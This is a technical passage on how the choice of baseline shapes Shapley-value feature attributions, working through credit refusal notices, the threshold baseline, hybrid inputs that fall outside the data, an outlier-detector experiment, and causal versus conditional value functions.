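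Matching also conflicts with the purpose of a refusal notice. Shanklin and colleagues note that the official interpretation forbids a lender that uses a scoring system to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender that always matched on history could never list it as a reason, even though history lost this applicant 32 points relative to the average applicant. Notices are also supposed to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. If a model penalised applicants for their sex but the baseline always matched the applicant's sex, the score for sex would be zero. A matched baseline can help an applicant plan their next application, but someone checking the model for discrimination needs a baseline that differs from the applicant in the protected feature.

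Sundararajan and Najmi accept that this freedom has drawbacks, because somebody has to choose the baseline and readers have to keep it in mind when they interpret the scores. They suggest averaging over many baselines when none is clearly better than the others.

### What zero means

Setting every baseline value to zero is still a choice of reference applicant. On the scorecard, an applicant with no income, no debt and no history would get 600 points. Compared with this baseline, the refused applicant's 568 divides into +60 for income, −100 for debt and +8 for history. A monthly income of 3,000 dollars now counts in the applicant's favour because it is more than zero. As Chen and colleagues note, explaining a linear model by multiplying each weight by the applicant's value implicitly makes the same comparison with zero.

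Zero can also be an arbitrary label. Chen and colleagues consider a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. If 0 stands for male, a man's gender scores 0 against the all-zero baseline, which suggests that being male has no effect on the prediction. If 1 stands for male, his gender scores −10, which suggests that being male lowers the prediction. The man and the model's predictions are the same in both cases, but the all-zero baseline is male under the first coding and female under the second. Under both codings, the baseline also has zero height and zero weight.

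This doesn't violate affine scale invariance, which applies only if a male baseline stays male when the coding changes. A baseline defined as "all zeros" stays at zero even when zero no longer means male.

The mean changes with the coding, so a man's gender score stays the same. Suppose half of the people in the data are men. If male is coded as 0, the model adds 10 for women, and a man's gender scores 10 × (0 − 0.5) = −5. If male is coded as 1, the model subtracts 10 for men, and the score is −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5. The mean also gives sensible reference values for height and weight, and a person of average height scores zero for height.

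The mean still depends on some coding decisions, such as whether the lender uses income or its logarithm. For two applicants with incomes of 1 and 9, the mean income is 5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 3. A median avoids this problem when the data have a single middle value, because taking logarithms doesn't change which applicant is in the middle.

Chen and colleagues also object to the mean because it can produce an applicant who is half male and half female, which never occurs in their data. The problem gets worse for features with more than two categories, such as occupation. They further doubt that any single baseline can represent missing information, since a value equal to the mean is still information about the applicant but gets no credit.

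A "zero baseline" can mean either of these choices. Analysts often standardise their data, shifting and rescaling each feature so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. An all-zero input is then the average case. With raw data, an all-zero input may not match any real applicant. A report that gives the baseline as zero without describing the preprocessing therefore doesn't identify what the refused applicant was compared with.

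### A baseline on the pass mark

The just-approved applicants in the table score a few points above the pass mark. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network), proposed a baseline whose output is exactly at the pass mark. They call an output neutral if the user's decision depends on whether the model's output is above or below it. For the invented lender, the neutral output is 640. The Shapley scores then add up to 568 − 640 = −72, the applicant's shortfall in points.

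Many combinations of income, debt and history score exactly 640, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. Izzo and colleagues choose the combination in which every feature is equally favourable relative to its own distribution. To find it, they start with the worst value of each feature and improve all the features together, percentile by percentile, until the output is neutral.

To apply this to the scorecard, suppose that incomes are spread evenly from 1 to 9, debts from 0 to 80 and histories from 0 to 20. Let p be the fraction of the way from the worst value to the best, so that income is 1 + 8p, debt is 80 − 80p and history is 20p. The score is then 460 + 400p, which reaches 640 when p is 0.45. The baseline is therefore (4.6, 44, 9), and the applicant's attributions are −32 for income, −12 for debt and −28 for history.

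Debt now comes last, although it came first against the average just-approved applicant. The two baselines are only 6 points apart in total, but their feature values differ widely because the percentile rule treats each feature separately, whereas the just-approved applicants in this example tend to combine small debts with short histories. Placing the baseline on the pass mark fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the features.

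Izzo and colleagues prove that their rule finds a baseline for a single-layer network whenever the network can produce the neutral output. They assume that each unit's output changes continuously and in only one direction, and that every feature has a continuous distribution, which excludes yes-or-no features. For deeper networks, they split the network into single-layer pieces and search backwards from the output, which produces many baselines that they use together. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

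In 2020, they tested the method on classifiers with a decision threshold of 0.5. They compared it with baselines of zero, the average, points sampled from the data, and the data point furthest from the target. One set of tests used 100 artificial datasets, each with five independent features. Another used 23 features from the records of credit-card clients, some of whom had defaulted. To keep the computation manageable, they reduced the 29,351 records to a balanced sample of about 300.

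One test removed features by setting them to their baseline values and measured how confident the classifier remained. Confidence fell steadily to zero on both kinds of data only with the threshold baseline. It reaches zero by design, because an input made up entirely of threshold-baseline values has an output of 0.5. The other test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaced each method's top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much worse it became. Baselines sampled from the data did best on the artificial datasets, and the threshold baseline did best on the credit-card sample. Izzo and colleagues concluded that the two rank features about equally well. The tests therefore give little reason to expect better rankings from the threshold baseline, whose advantage is that its scores add up to the distance from the decision threshold.

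### Refusals by more complex models

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo adapted Baseline Shapley to refusal notices. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) compare a refused applicant with an approved reference and divide the difference in predicted risk among the features. They measure risk as the log-odds of default, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of default. Credit models usually have a simpler form on this scale. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure.

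Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open. They report that lenders commonly use values at or near the best in the data, and suggest that percentiles such as the median may be more reasonable. A reference at the nearest point on the decision boundary would show an applicant the smallest change needed for approval. But the boundary is an estimate, and a lender might struggle to explain why each customer has a different reference. The nearest point may also require changes the applicant cannot make, so the search could be limited to features that are easier to change.

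A 2022 illustration of the method used a neural network trained on simulated credit-card data for 50,000 customers. The model refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. The reference applicant has the 75th-percentile value of each feature and a default probability of 1.6%. One refused applicant has a default probability of 29.4%, which is 3.24 higher than the reference on the log-odds scale. The age of the applicant's credit record accounts for 1.93 of this difference, and the number of recent credit inquiries accounts for 1.01. The three features that measure overdue payments are attributed zero because neither applicant has any overdue accounts.

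The log-odds at the 25% threshold are −1.10 and the applicant's are −0.88, so the applicant missed approval by only 0.22. About 93% of the difference that the scores explain lies on the approved side of the threshold. The scores explain the gap between this applicant and an excellent customer, which is much larger than the gap that led the bank to refuse the card.

Shanklin and colleagues criticise distant references on similar grounds. A notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and show the applicant where the application fell short. They therefore recommend a reference close to the approval boundary, on the side nearest to the applicant. They note that one of the regulator's two examples also compares applicants with those who narrowly passed.

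Baseline Shapley may not select the right reasons when features interact. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other features are. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove the full 4. If the figure for credit use in the applicant's file is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

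Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a single penalty of 4 applies if either of two features is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives neither feature any credit, while Baseline Shapley gives each 2. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement, but they argue that a lender using Baseline Shapley to select reasons has to justify dividing joint effects this way.

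Sudjianto, who worked on the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov have since measured how often the choice of reference changes the leading reason. They simulated credit records and trained a model of many small decision trees to predict default. The model refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They divided the features into six groups and calculated Baseline Shapley scores for 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. In one version they drew the 50 at random from all who had narrowly passed, and in the other they chose those whom the trees most often sorted into the same final branches as the applicant.

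Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. When Sudjianto and Burakov instead kept the references fixed and replaced the trained model with the formula that had generated the defaults, the leading reason changed for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of references, all of whom had narrowly passed, changed the leading reason more often than the model's errors did. The simulation was designed to include strong interactions, so the percentages may not carry over to a real lender.

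One applicant, chosen because the change was especially large, had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. The random references also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had any late payments. Late payments therefore had the highest score, 1.87, while the group of features for cards and similar accounts scored −0.07. The similar references all had late payments and used only 27% of their available credit on average. Against them, the score for late payments fell to 0.61, and the score for cards rose to 1.14, the highest. The similar references partly matched the applicant's late payments, much as the third baseline matched the applicant's history in the scorecard example.

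These models are not additive, so their scores also depend on the hybrids. Nair and colleagues warn that when features are closely correlated, some hybrids may lie outside the data, where the model is unreliable. They recommend switching such features together as one. Sudjianto and Burakov do this for credit limit, balance and the percentage of credit used, because changing only one would produce a record no applicant could have. They did not check whether the combinations across groups were plausible.

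## Two features that always agree: how hybrid inputs decide the scores

An example with two features shows what happens when hybrids fall outside the data. A warehouse door has two sensors, and each reads 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed. The sensors have always agreed, and the door is open half the time, so the records contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. A model uses the two readings to predict heat loss, which is 0 kilowatts when the door is closed and 1 kilowatt when it is open. The target input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). In the hybrids (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sensors disagree, which never happens in the records.

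### Three models with the same predictions

Each of these formulas fits the records perfectly:

| Model | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product: x1·x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single sensor: x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spike: x1·x2 + 10·x1(1 − x2) | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The extra term in the spike model is zero whenever the sensors agree, so no test on real records would reveal it. The models differ only on the hybrid (1, 0), but this is enough to change the Baseline Shapley scores:

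| Model | Sensor 1 switches first | Sensor 1 switches second | Score of sensor 1 | Sensor 2 switches first | Sensor 2 switches second | Score of sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Single sensor | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Spike | 10 − 0 = 10 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 5.5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −4.5 |

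The scores add up to 1 in every row. Sarpong and Commey use the product as a running example and point out that neither hybrid occurs in the data if the two features are always equal.

Let h10 and h01 be the model's outputs on the hybrids (1, 0) and (0, 1). Because the outputs on the two real inputs are 0 and 1, the calculation reduces to

φ_1 = ½ + ½(h10 − h01)

φ_2 = ½ − ½(h10 − h01)

Everything after the first ½ depends on two outputs that nobody can check against a measurement, and a detail of the training program may decide them. A decision tree can separate the records perfectly by splitting on either sensor. If the program breaks the tie by taking the first column, the result is the single-sensor model, with scores of 1 and 0. Swapping the columns before training would then give the other sensor the score of 1.

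### Why the data fix only the sum

The same freedom exists with any number of features. Suppose the target x and the baseline x′ differ in every feature and none of their hybrids occurs in the data. Then for any numbers a_1, …, a_n that add up to f(x) − f(x′), there is a model that agrees with f on all the data and has exactly these numbers as its scores.

1. Define a new model g that equals f everywhere except on the hybrids. On the hybrid for coalition S, let g output f(x′) plus the sum of a_j over the features j in S. No two coalitions produce the same hybrid, because the target and the baseline differ in every feature, so the definition never assigns two outputs to one input.
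2. The rule also gives the right output for the two real inputs. For the empty coalition it gives f(x′). For the full coalition it gives f(x′) + [f(x) − f(x′)] = f(x).
3. Adding feature i to any coalition S without it therefore changes the output by the same amount, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = a_i.
4. As with the linear scorecard, all the differences for a feature are equal, so its score is a_i.

The data therefore determine only the sum of the scores. If some features have the same value in both inputs, the proof applies to the features whose values differ.

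Hybrids that occur in the data narrow the possible scores, but a single missing hybrid can still leave the scores undetermined. In the door example, a measurement for (1, 0) would fix h10 but leave h01 free, so any pair of scores that adds up to 1 would remain possible. With more features, each hybrid has less effect on the scores. With ten features, raising the output on one hybrid with five target values raises the scores of those five features by 1/1260 of the increase and lowers the scores of the other five by the same amount.

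Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, describe the problem as a lack of robustness. They multiply the difference between two models' outputs for an input by the probability density of that input. If this product is small everywhere, the models differ much only where data are rare. They prove that no limit on the product, however small, limits how much the value function of Baseline Shapley can differ between the two models. Replacing the 10 in the spike model with a million would leave the product at zero, because the sensors never disagree.

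This can happen even when the features are not identical. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) generated two features with a correlation of 0.85 and an outcome equal to the first. They compared the true formula with a version that added five times the second feature, but only outside a region estimated to contain 99.9% of the data. Both had a test error of zero. They scored the features with a causal variant of averaged-baseline Shapley, in which setting the first feature also shifts the second, which depends on it. The first feature ranked higher for all 500 inputs they explained when they used the true formula, but the second ranked higher for more than half of those inputs when they used the altered one. Taufiq and colleagues chose the alteration to cause trouble, so the result doesn't show how far scores usually move.

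### Whether outputs on impossible inputs matter

Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the properties of an object from the numbers entered into a program. The sensors always agree, but anyone can enter (1, 0) and see the model's output. Janzing and colleagues use the same data and single-sensor model as in the door example. They consider zero the correct score for the second feature because the model doesn't use that feature. Averaging over baselines gives that zero, but conditional Shapley doesn't, because it gives all three door models the same scores.

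Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that a model has learned little about inputs unlike any in its training data. Its outputs on such inputs may be irrelevant to its prediction for a realistic input, yet they change the explanation of that prediction.

The door example suggests that the answer depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose sensor 2 breaks and always reads 0. When the door opens, the product model will predict no heat loss, the single-sensor model 1 kilowatt and the spike model 10 kilowatts. An engineer planning for broken sensors needs to know these differences. But for someone who asks why today's prediction is 1 kilowatt instead of 0, a score of −4.5 for sensor 2 is misleading, because heat loss is higher in every record where the sensor reads 1.

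### The mean baseline and the average over real baselines

The mean of the records is (0.5, 0.5). With this mean as the baseline, the product model outputs 0.25 at the baseline and 0.5 at both hybrids, (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Each sensor contributes 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 when it switches first and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when it switches second, so each scores the average, 0.375.

Averaging over the two real baselines gives a different result, 0.25 for each sensor. Each sensor scores 0.5 against (0, 0) and 0 against (1, 1), because the second baseline is the same as the target.

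| Model | Baseline (0, 0) | Mean baseline (0.5, 0.5) | Average over (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Single sensor | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Spike | 5.5 and −4.5 | 1.625 and −3.375 | 2.75 and −2.25 |

The two methods agree for the single-sensor model because it is linear. Averaging a linear model's scores, b_i(x_i − z_i), over many baselines z replaces z_i with its mean, which gives the score against the mean baseline. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) recommend averaging over real baselines, except for linear models. Their advice corrected an earlier version of DeepSHAP, a fast method for approximating Shapley values in neural networks, which had used the mean as its only baseline.

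For the product, the model's output at the mean is 0.25, while its mean output is 0.5, so the two sets of scores have different sums. The average heat loss would be 0.25 if the sensors were independent, with all four combinations equally likely. For these three formulas, the mean baseline gives the same scores as joint-marginal Shapley, which draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that drawing features separately produces even more unrealistic inputs than averaged-baseline Shapley does.

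A mean baseline can also make the sum of the scores differ between models. No sensor ever reads 0.5, so the baseline is itself an impossible input, and the three models give different outputs for it. Their scores add up to 0.75, 0.5 and −1.75. With real baselines, the data determine the sum, so it is the same for all three models. But averaging over real baselines still uses the hybrids (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it still gives the spike model a negative score for sensor 2.

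### When hybrids do less harm

The proof shows which scores are possible, but most trained models are less extreme than the spike model. If features depend on each other only weakly, training corrects bad outputs on hybrids because similar inputs occur in the data. Suppose the sensors disagreed in 1% of the records, half of those records were (1, 0), and the true heat loss for (1, 0) was 0. In a training set of 10,000 records, the spike model would then be wrong by 10 on about 50. Its mean squared error would be about 0.5, twice the variance of the heat loss itself, so any training procedure would remove the spike term.

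*Interpreting Parton Distributions with Shapley Values* (2026), a study of how a proton's momentum is divided among its constituents, notes that features in particle physics usually correlate strongly. It cites earlier work on classifying particle jets, in which assuming that features are independent distorted the scores.

A table of correlations can miss dependence between features. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with two independent, normally distributed features and a third that is their product. The product has zero correlation with either of the others, yet the first two determine it. If the target is (2, 3, 6) and the baseline is (1, 1, 1), the hybrids include (2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 6). In all six hybrids, the third value is not the product of the first two, so the data determine only the sum of the scores.

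Choosing a baseline close to the target can reduce the number of hybrids. If the two differ on all ten features, there are 1,022 hybrids, but if they match on seven, there are only six. Chen, Lundberg and Lee group people by features such as age and sex and draw baselines from the target person's own group. They suggest that this could reduce the number of unrealistic inputs, but they didn't measure whether it does. Taufiq and colleagues mention a related method, Neighbourhood SHAP, which explains how the model behaves near the target. Its developers found it robust to changes in the model outside the data.

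How close the baseline must be to the target depends on how closely the features agree. Suppose two thermometers always show the same temperature, and a model calculates 5x1 − 4x2. Its output is always the correct temperature. For a target of 20 degrees and a baseline of 10, the scores are 50 and −40. With a baseline of 19, they are 5 and −4, so they shrink in proportion to the difference they explain. A baseline of 19 helps only if the thermometers often differ by a degree, because (20, 19) is then an ordinary input and training would correct the model's prediction of 24 degrees.

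The scores also depend on how the model extrapolates to hybrids, but small disagreements there change the scores only slightly. If two models agree on the target and the baseline, and their outputs on any hybrid differ by at most ε, their scores for a feature differ by at most 2ε(1 − 1/n). Each comparison in the Shapley formula involves two outputs and can shift by at most 2ε, except for the two comparisons that include the target or the baseline, which can shift by at most ε.

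Some models also cannot produce extreme outputs. A regression tree predicts averages of training outcomes, and a random forest averages the predictions of many trees. On the door records, their outputs on hybrids lie between 0 and 1, so by the formula for two features the scores do too. This rules out scores of 5.5 and −4.5 but still allows either an equal split or giving everything to one sensor. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Hooker and Mentch that importance measures based on replacing feature values are highly sensitive to how a model extrapolates.

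Smoothness alone is not enough, since the thermometer model is linear and therefore already very smooth. A penalty on the sum of squared weights would help more. Among pairs of weights that add up to 1, that sum is smallest when both weights are 0.5, so training with this penalty would give the thermometers equal weights and equal scores.

### Grouping features that move together

The two sensors can also be treated as one feature that switches from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in a single step, which requires no hybrid inputs. The pair scores 1 under all three models because its score is the sum of the two sensors' individual scores, and the data determine that sum.

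Adding up separate scores afterwards is not the same. Suppose the records also show whether the lights are on, independently of the door, and the model is x1·x2 + 10·x1(1 − x2)·x3, where x3 is 1 when the lights are on. In real records the lights never affect the prediction. For a target of (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the scores are:

| Method | Both sensors | Lights |
|---|---|---|
| Score all three features, then add up the sensors | 2.17 − 2.83 = −0.67 (rounded) | 1.67 |
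| Group the sensors, then score the pair and the lights | 1 | 0 |

The 1.67 for the lights comes from the hybrid (1, 0, 1), in which the sensors disagree. Grouping the sensors first prevents this hybrid. Chen, Lundberg and Lee instead score sets of genes by adding up the scores of the individual genes, with a correction for genes that belong to several sets. This makes a model with thousands of features easier to read, but the sums still depend on hybrids that split a set between target and baseline values.

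How the data came about often shows which features belong together, as with the three credit-card features that Sudjianto and Burakov switched together. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the product has to be in the same group as both features it comes from. Grouping doesn't help with dependence between groups.

Grouping also changes the scores of features outside the group. For the model x1·x2·x3, with every feature rising from 0 to 1, each feature scores 1/3. If the first two form a group, the pair scores 1/2 and the third feature's score rises to 1/2. Kumar and colleagues show that conditional Shapley has a similar problem. If a dataset contains the same column twice, the scores of the other features depend on whether the copies count as one feature or two. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different scores if only one of them treats a protected characteristic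 and its exact proxy as a single feature. An auditor who groups them also cannot tell from the score which column the model uses, and would have to run the model on inputs where the two columns disagree to find out.

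## An outlier detector misled by hybrid inputs

The models in the previous section were designed to produce misleading scores. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) found misleading scores for an ordinary outlier detector. They used artificial data, so they knew in advance which features made each outlier unusual.

### Twenty readings of one hidden bit

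Frye and colleagues generated datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each. Every point has a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 99% of the points, each feature equals this bit plus normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features follow the opposite bit. An outlier whose hidden bit is 0 has values near 1 for x1 to x5 and near 0 for x6 to x20, which is a rare combination of individually common values.

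Isolation forests trained separately on eight synthetic datasets, with σ between 0.01 and 0.15, classified every point correctly. An isolation forest splits the data at random values of random features and treats a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest.

They then explained the detector's outputs with two kinds of Shapley scores. The averaged-baseline version filled in absent features with values from many data points, so the experiment did not test the use of a single baseline. The conditional version drew absent features from the exact conditional distributions, which were known because the data were artificial. An explanation counted as wrong unless x1 to x5 received the five highest scores. With averaged baselines, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at σ = 0.15. The conditional version made far fewer errors over the whole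 range of noise levels.

This standard is strict because one misplaced feature makes an explanation wrong. For one outlier at σ = 0.05, x7 scored higher than x2, x4 and x5, although x7 was a normal reading of the hidden bit. Someone checking the highest-scoring features would still have found some of the abnormal ones, but would also have checked a normal one.

### How splicing creates outliers

Without noise, there are only two kinds of normal point, one with 0 on every feature and one with 1 on every feature. Take an outlier with 1 on x1 to x5 and 0 on the rest. Its hybrids depend on which kind of normal point is the baseline:

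| Features that keep the outlier's values | Hybrid with the all-0 baseline | Hybrid with the all-1 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to x5 | The outlier itself | All 1, a normal point |
| x6 to x20 | All 0, a normal point | The outlier itself |
| x6 to x10 | All 0, a normal point | 0 on x6 to x10 and 1 elsewhere, a new kind of outlier |

The last hybrid never occurs in the data. It contains no abnormal reading from the target, but it breaks the pattern that normal points follow, so it is reasonable for a detector to flag it. Features x6 to x10 then get credit for making the input unusual. Frye and colleagues found that, for coalitions without any of the first five features, the detector often classified the spliced inputs as outliers. With conditional sampling, its outputs for these coalitions matched those for real data.

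Suppose, as a simplification, that the detector outputs 1 for the outlier and 0 for both kinds of normal point. Against the all-0 baseline, x6 to x20 have the same values in both inputs and score zero, so x1 to x5 share the whole difference of 1. Against the all-1 baseline, x1 to x5 score zero and x6 to x20 share the difference. Averaging over the two baselines gives half the credit to x1 to x5 and half to the normal features, x6 to x20.

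Conditional Shapley gives the first five features more credit. Only outliers combine a 1 among the first five features with a 0 among the other fifteen, so the average output jumps from about 0 to about 1 once the coalition contains a feature from each group. In three quarters of the orderings, one of the fifteen comes first and one of the five causes the jump, so the five share 3/4 of the credit and the fifteen share 1/4.

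| Method | Average score of x1 to x5 | Average score of x6 to x20 |
|---|---|---|
| All-0 baseline | 0.2 | 0 |
| All-1 baseline | 0 | 0.067 |
| Average over both baselines | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.15 | 0.017 |

On average, an abnormal feature scores three times as much as a normal one with averaged baselines and nine times as much with conditional Shapley. In the first three rows, but not the last, how credit is divided within each group depends on the detector's outputs for hybrids. A forest built from random splits won't treat all the features alike, so a feature such as x7 can score higher than one of the five. Noise makes the scores more uneven because some splits fall between points that differ only by noise.

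### What carries over to a single baseline

Every hybrid in the experiment combines the outlier with one baseline point, so a calculation with only that baseline would use the same kind of hybrid. The experiment's error rates would not apply to that calculation, because they come from rankings of averaged scores. In the simplified example, the all-1 baseline always gives a wrong explanation by this standard. The first five features score zero, while the scores of x6 to x20 add up to 1, so at least one of those must be positive. With the all-0 baseline, the explanation is right whenever each of the first five has a positive score.

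The all-1 baseline is still a legitimate choice. Compared with a normal point that reads 1 everywhere, the outlier differs in the fifteen features where it reads 0. As with the refused loan, the explanation depends on the comparison, but this explanation is less useful to someone who wants to know which readings to check.

*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) recommends using the nearest cluster of normal points as the baseline, since this gives the most efficient explanation. The example outlier differs from the all-0 point in five features and from the all-1 point in fifteen, so this rule selects the all-0 point, which is the more useful baseline. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) similarly draws its comparison cases from data points that resemble the anomaly. The mean, about 0.5 on every feature,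 would be a poor choice because the detector might flag it as well.

Measuring how often a single baseline misleads would require repeating the experiment with noise and a fixed rule for choosing the baseline. Even using the nearest normal point as the baseline creates hybrids in which only some of the first five features are abnormal. No such hybrids occur in the data, and the detector could respond to them so unevenly that one of the five features gets a negative score.

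### A negative score for a useful feature

To describe a model's overall behaviour, Frye and colleagues also explained the probability that the model gave to the correct class in each case, then averaged each feature's scores over all cases in the dataset. These global scores add up to the model's accuracy, defined here as the average probability it gives to the correct class, minus a term that depends on how common the classes are. A global score therefore looks like the feature's contribution to the accuracy.

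In one experiment, a neural network was trained to predict whether abalone, a kind of sea snail, were older or younger than the median age. It classified 78% of the test cases correctly. Its eight input features included four weights and three lengths that are closely correlated. With averaged baselines, one feature got a large negative global score, which suggests that the model would be more accurate without it, while the conditional scores stayed positive.

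A smaller example explains how this can happen. Frye and colleagues constructed a dataset with two features, which they suggest reading as the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment, and an outcome that could stand for death. The following numbers are invented:

| Severe disease | Intensive treatment | Share of patients | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 45% | 20% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 10% |
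| Yes | No | 5% | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 80% |

At each level of severity, the risk of death is 10 percentage points lower for patients with intensive treatment. But most of them are severely ill, so 73% of them die, compared with 27% of the others. Suppose the model predicts all four risks correctly. Its adjustment for treatment lowers the predicted risk of death for patients with intensive treatment, most of whom die, and raises it for the others, most of whom survive. In both groups, the adjustment therefore usually lowers the predicted probability of what happened. As a result, treatment gets a global score of −0.023, and severity gets 0.217.

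The negative score would mislead someone deciding whether to keep the feature. The model gives the correct outcome an average probability of 0.694, compared with 0.692 for the best model that uses only severity, so treatment information slightly improves predictions. Conditional Shapley gives treatment a positive global score of 0.054, because a patient's treatment alone helps predict who dies.

Frye and colleagues attribute the negative score to combinations, such as mild disease with intensive treatment, that appear more often in the spliced inputs than in the data. In the invented example, the model's output is correct even for these combinations, so errors on hybrids do not explain the score. The score of −0.023 reflects how the formula uses treatment, not how much treatment helps prediction. Any choice of a single baseline gives the same global scores in this example, because death and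 survival are equally common. The abalone network may also give unreliable outputs for impossible animals, such as one with the length of a large abalone and the weight of a small one.

### The case for setting inputs

The explanations in the outlier experiment are wrong if their purpose is to show why a point is unusual, but they may still be correct if their purpose is to describe the detector. Janzing and colleagues defend the second purpose with an argument from causal inference.

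They distinguish observing a value from setting it. In the outlier data, observing that x6 is 0 suggests that the hidden bit is 0, and therefore that most of the other features are 0 as well. Entering 0 as the sixth input of the detector does not change the other nineteen. In the terminology of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this is an intervention. To measure its effect, the absent features must keep their usual joint distribution, whatever values the present features have. For a set S of present features,

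E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S; X_rest) ]

where "do" means that someone sets the inputs to these values. The right-hand side is the value function of averaged-baseline Shapley. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider it the right definition, although Lundberg and Lee had introduced it as an approximation to the conditional one. They warn against "improving" the SHAP software by estimating conditional averages more accurately.

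The argument requires only that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any program, so it doesn't depend on knowing how the features affect each other in the world. It also applies to a single baseline, since each hybrid is then an experiment that sets every input to a chosen value. The model has an output for every such input, including those that never occur in the data, and these outputs show what it computes. In the door example, only impossible inputs distinguish the single-sensor model from the product model.

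This defence is particularly strong for an outlier detector, whose purpose is to assess unfamiliar inputs. If x6 to x10 failed together, the resulting input could look exactly like one of the hybrids in the experiment. An engineer would want the detector to flag that input, and to know which features the detector responds to.

Janzing and colleagues supported their position with tests on linear models, taking b_i(x_i − E[X_i]), a feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean, as the correct score. Averaged-baseline scores came closer to this value than conditional scores did, both in simulations with 3 and 10 correlated features and on smartphone measurements of people's movements. But for a linear model, this value is the averaged-baseline score, so the researchers assumed the definition they were trying to support. The outlier experiment has a similar limitation,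 because its correct answers describe how the data arose rather than how the detector works.

### Loans and genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither method is right for every purpose. An explanation can be true to the model, reflecting what the model does with its inputs, or true to the data, reflecting relationships in the world that several models could capture equally well.

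Their example for the first purpose is an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what would change the lender's decision. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a lending platform. For each applicant, they ranked the features once by averaged-baseline scores and once by conditional scores. They then followed each ranking, changing up to ten features to their average values, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the averaged-baseline ranking.

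The result shows that the averaged-baseline ranking is better for changing this model's output, but the arithmetic of a linear model largely guarantees this result, because the size of a feature's score equals the size of the change in log-odds when that feature moves to its average. The test also changes one feature while holding the others fixed, which may be impossible for a real applicant. For example, paying off a loan can change both the amount owed and the number of open accounts.

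For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measured in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response as the sum of the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to use only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by averaged-baseline scores. A researcher choosing genes for further experiments would rather include a correlated gene that the model doesn't use than miss one that affects the response.

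Changing the model also solved the problem. An elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, recovered about as many genes with averaged-baseline scores as the lasso did with conditional scores. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores for the lasso took six hours. A score that is true to the model can therefore also be informative about the data if the model spreads weight over correlated features.

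Chen and colleagues nevertheless prefer explanations that are true to the model for most applications. In a mortality model trained on 25,535 people from a US health survey, body mass index got non-zero conditional scores even though the model did not use it, because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. Such scores could help an auditor find out whether a model indirectly relies on a characteristic its developers left out. But someone who wanted to lower the model's prediction could not do so by changing the body mass index entered into it.

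### The objection that nobody trained the model on hybrids

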